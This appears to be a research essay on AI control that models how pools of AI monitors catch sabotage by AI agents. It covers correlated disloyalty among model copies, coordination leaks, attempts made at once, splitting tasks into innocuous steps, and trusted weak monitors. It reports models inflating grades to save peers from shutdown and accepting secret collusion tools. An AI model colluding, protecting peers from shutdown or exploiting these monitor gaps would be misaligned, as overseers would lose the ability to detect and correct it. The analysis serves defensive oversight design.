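Some evidence suggests that AI systems cooperate in ways nobody asked for. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors after stations adopted pricing software that adapts to rivals. The programs probably learned to keep prices high. Closer to monitoring, Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that models grading other models sometimes inflated the scores of weak ones to save them from shutdown.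 Neither case shows how often an AI code reviewer would let sabotage through.

#### What independence would have to mean

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open question exactly how independence should be defined for such safety methods to work. Two sessions of one model that can't communicate are independent in the sense that neither can influence the other. But they tend to miss the same attacks, and if one would deliberately let an attack through, the other probably would too.

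A small calculation shows what this costs. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a model lets an attacker's changes through on purpose. Otherwise it misses 30 percent of them by accident, with independent errors, and one alarm is enough to block a change. The share of attacks that get through is:

| Monitors | Copies of one model | Different models with unrelated aims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.4% | 31.4% |
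| 3 | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.001% |

The figure never falls below 2 percent, however many copies the company adds. Detection theory favors buying many copies of one type because accidental errors shrink exponentially as the team grows, but adding copies doesn't reduce the risk from an aim they all share.

Vote weights fail because they depend on a monitor's record on test cases, and a disloyal monitor may have a perfect record if it cheats only when the attack is real.

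Coordination can also backfire if a disloyal monitor reveals the shared plan. In the earlier example with two monitors and three equally sensitive changes, a shared secret draw protects each change with probability 2/3, compared with 5/9 when each monitor picks at random. If one monitor works with the attacker, the attacker learns from the shared draw which change nobody will read. With separate draws, the loyal monitor still has a one-in-three chance of reading the attacked change. The shared draw remains better on average as long as the chance that one monitor is disloyal is below 25 percent.

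### One attacker or many

Adler and colleagues assume in their averages that attacks don't depend on who the defenders are. The basic security game has one attacker, who knows how likely each defense is and attacks once. These premises may not hold for an AI agent, because it may learn from experience and a company may run hundreds of copies of it.

Randomised plans cope well with an agent that learns. If the company makes a new secret draw for every change, the agent can learn nothing from past results except the odds, which the calculations already assume it knows. Fixed assignments are riskier for a mixed pool, because the agent may work out where the weak monitor is. A uniform pool avoids this risk because it has no weaker monitor to find.

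The foresight results are weaker against an agent that can adapt to its monitors. Mixing fast and slow robots helped only on average, against random attacks. By analogy, a company that can foresee its agents' work shouldn't count on an advantage from mixing monitors if those agents can adapt.

Agents that cooperate are harder to fit into the models, and this problem has already come up in practice. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which studies when a recruited agent gives in, cites an investigation by Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk for the research groups METR and Redwood Research. They examined how agents behaved and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

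Tests also suggest that models are willing to cooperate secretly. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered tools for collusion to four leading OpenAI and Claude models. All four accepted every neutral offer of one of the tools when no observer was mentioned. The two OpenAI models accepted both neutral tools whether or not the offer mentioned an observer. Accepting a tool is weaker evidence than using it to do harm.

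Many simultaneous attempts can make the choice of pool almost irrelevant. If one alarm blocks a change and every attempt has an independent chance of being caught, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is:

| Attempts made at once | One strong and two weak reviewers | Three middling reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 6% |
| 10 | 26% | 48% |
| 100 | 95% | 99.9% |

If the attempts come one after another and the company stops every agent at the first alarm, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds stays at 3 or 6 percent. When many agents cooperate, stopping them all quickly may therefore matter more than how the company divides its monitoring budget.

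Agents can also divide one harmful task among themselves. Hammond and colleagues warn that models that each seem safe when tested alone can cause harm together, for instance when every step looks innocuous. Monitors that judge one change at a time may then find nothing wrong, whatever their strengths, so at least one monitor has to examine several changes together.

### What a strong monitor can't replace

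In Adler and colleagues' model, a fast robot can do everything a slow one can, so the only reason to use slow robots is to save part of the speed budget. The analogy to AI monitors fails if weak monitors have abilities that strong ones lack. In *KWBench*, the best model failed 45 percent of the tasks that the second-best model passed. A pool that replaced the second-best model with another copy of the best would probably fail many of those tasks.

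Response time can also matter. Suppose an agent issues a command every two seconds and a strong monitor takes twenty seconds to check one. Ten copies of the monitor can keep up with the agent, but each command still waits twenty seconds. That delay is acceptable for a code change, but a command that needs an immediate answer may require a faster monitor, even if it is weaker.

Cost is a less permanent reason to keep weak monitors. In the escalation example, reviewing every action with the strong monitor would cost 20,000 units a day, ten times the company's budget. A tenfold fall in price would take about eleven months at Roodman and Bye's rate of 13-fold a year, or about seventeen months at fivefold a year. The company could then catch 90 percent of attacks instead of 45 percent. But if the strong monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless actions, false alarms would rise from two or three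 a day to about 50, so the weak monitor might still be useful as a second check.

#### Trust

A weak monitor can also be worth keeping because the company trusts it more. UK AISI's agenda suggests that a model might reliably supervise others if people can trust it to be honest or know that it is incapable of deceiving them. It may be easier to trust that a weaker model is incapable of deception.

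The next table compares three copies of a strong model that catches 90 percent of attacks with one such copy and two trusted weak monitors that catch 60 percent each. One alarm is enough, accidental errors are independent, and all copies of the strong model are either loyal or disloyal together. The share of attacks that get through is:

| Chance that the strong model is disloyal | Three strong copies | One strong, two trusted weak |
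|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 3.0% |

The mixed pool becomes better once the chance of disloyalty passes about 1.8 percent, although its average catch rate is 20 points lower.

This argument depends on the weak monitors being loyal, and their limited ability alone isn't enough evidence that they are. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, the study behind Fortune's report, found that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, acted to protect other models.

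The mixed pool's advantage also comes from its monitors' different aims rather than their different strengths. Three different strong models, each with a separate 2 percent chance of disloyalty, would let through only 0.16 percent of attacks. A company that can afford them would do better with that uniform pool, provided their aims are unrelated. Using different developers doesn't guarantee unrelated aims, since their models may learn from much of the same text.
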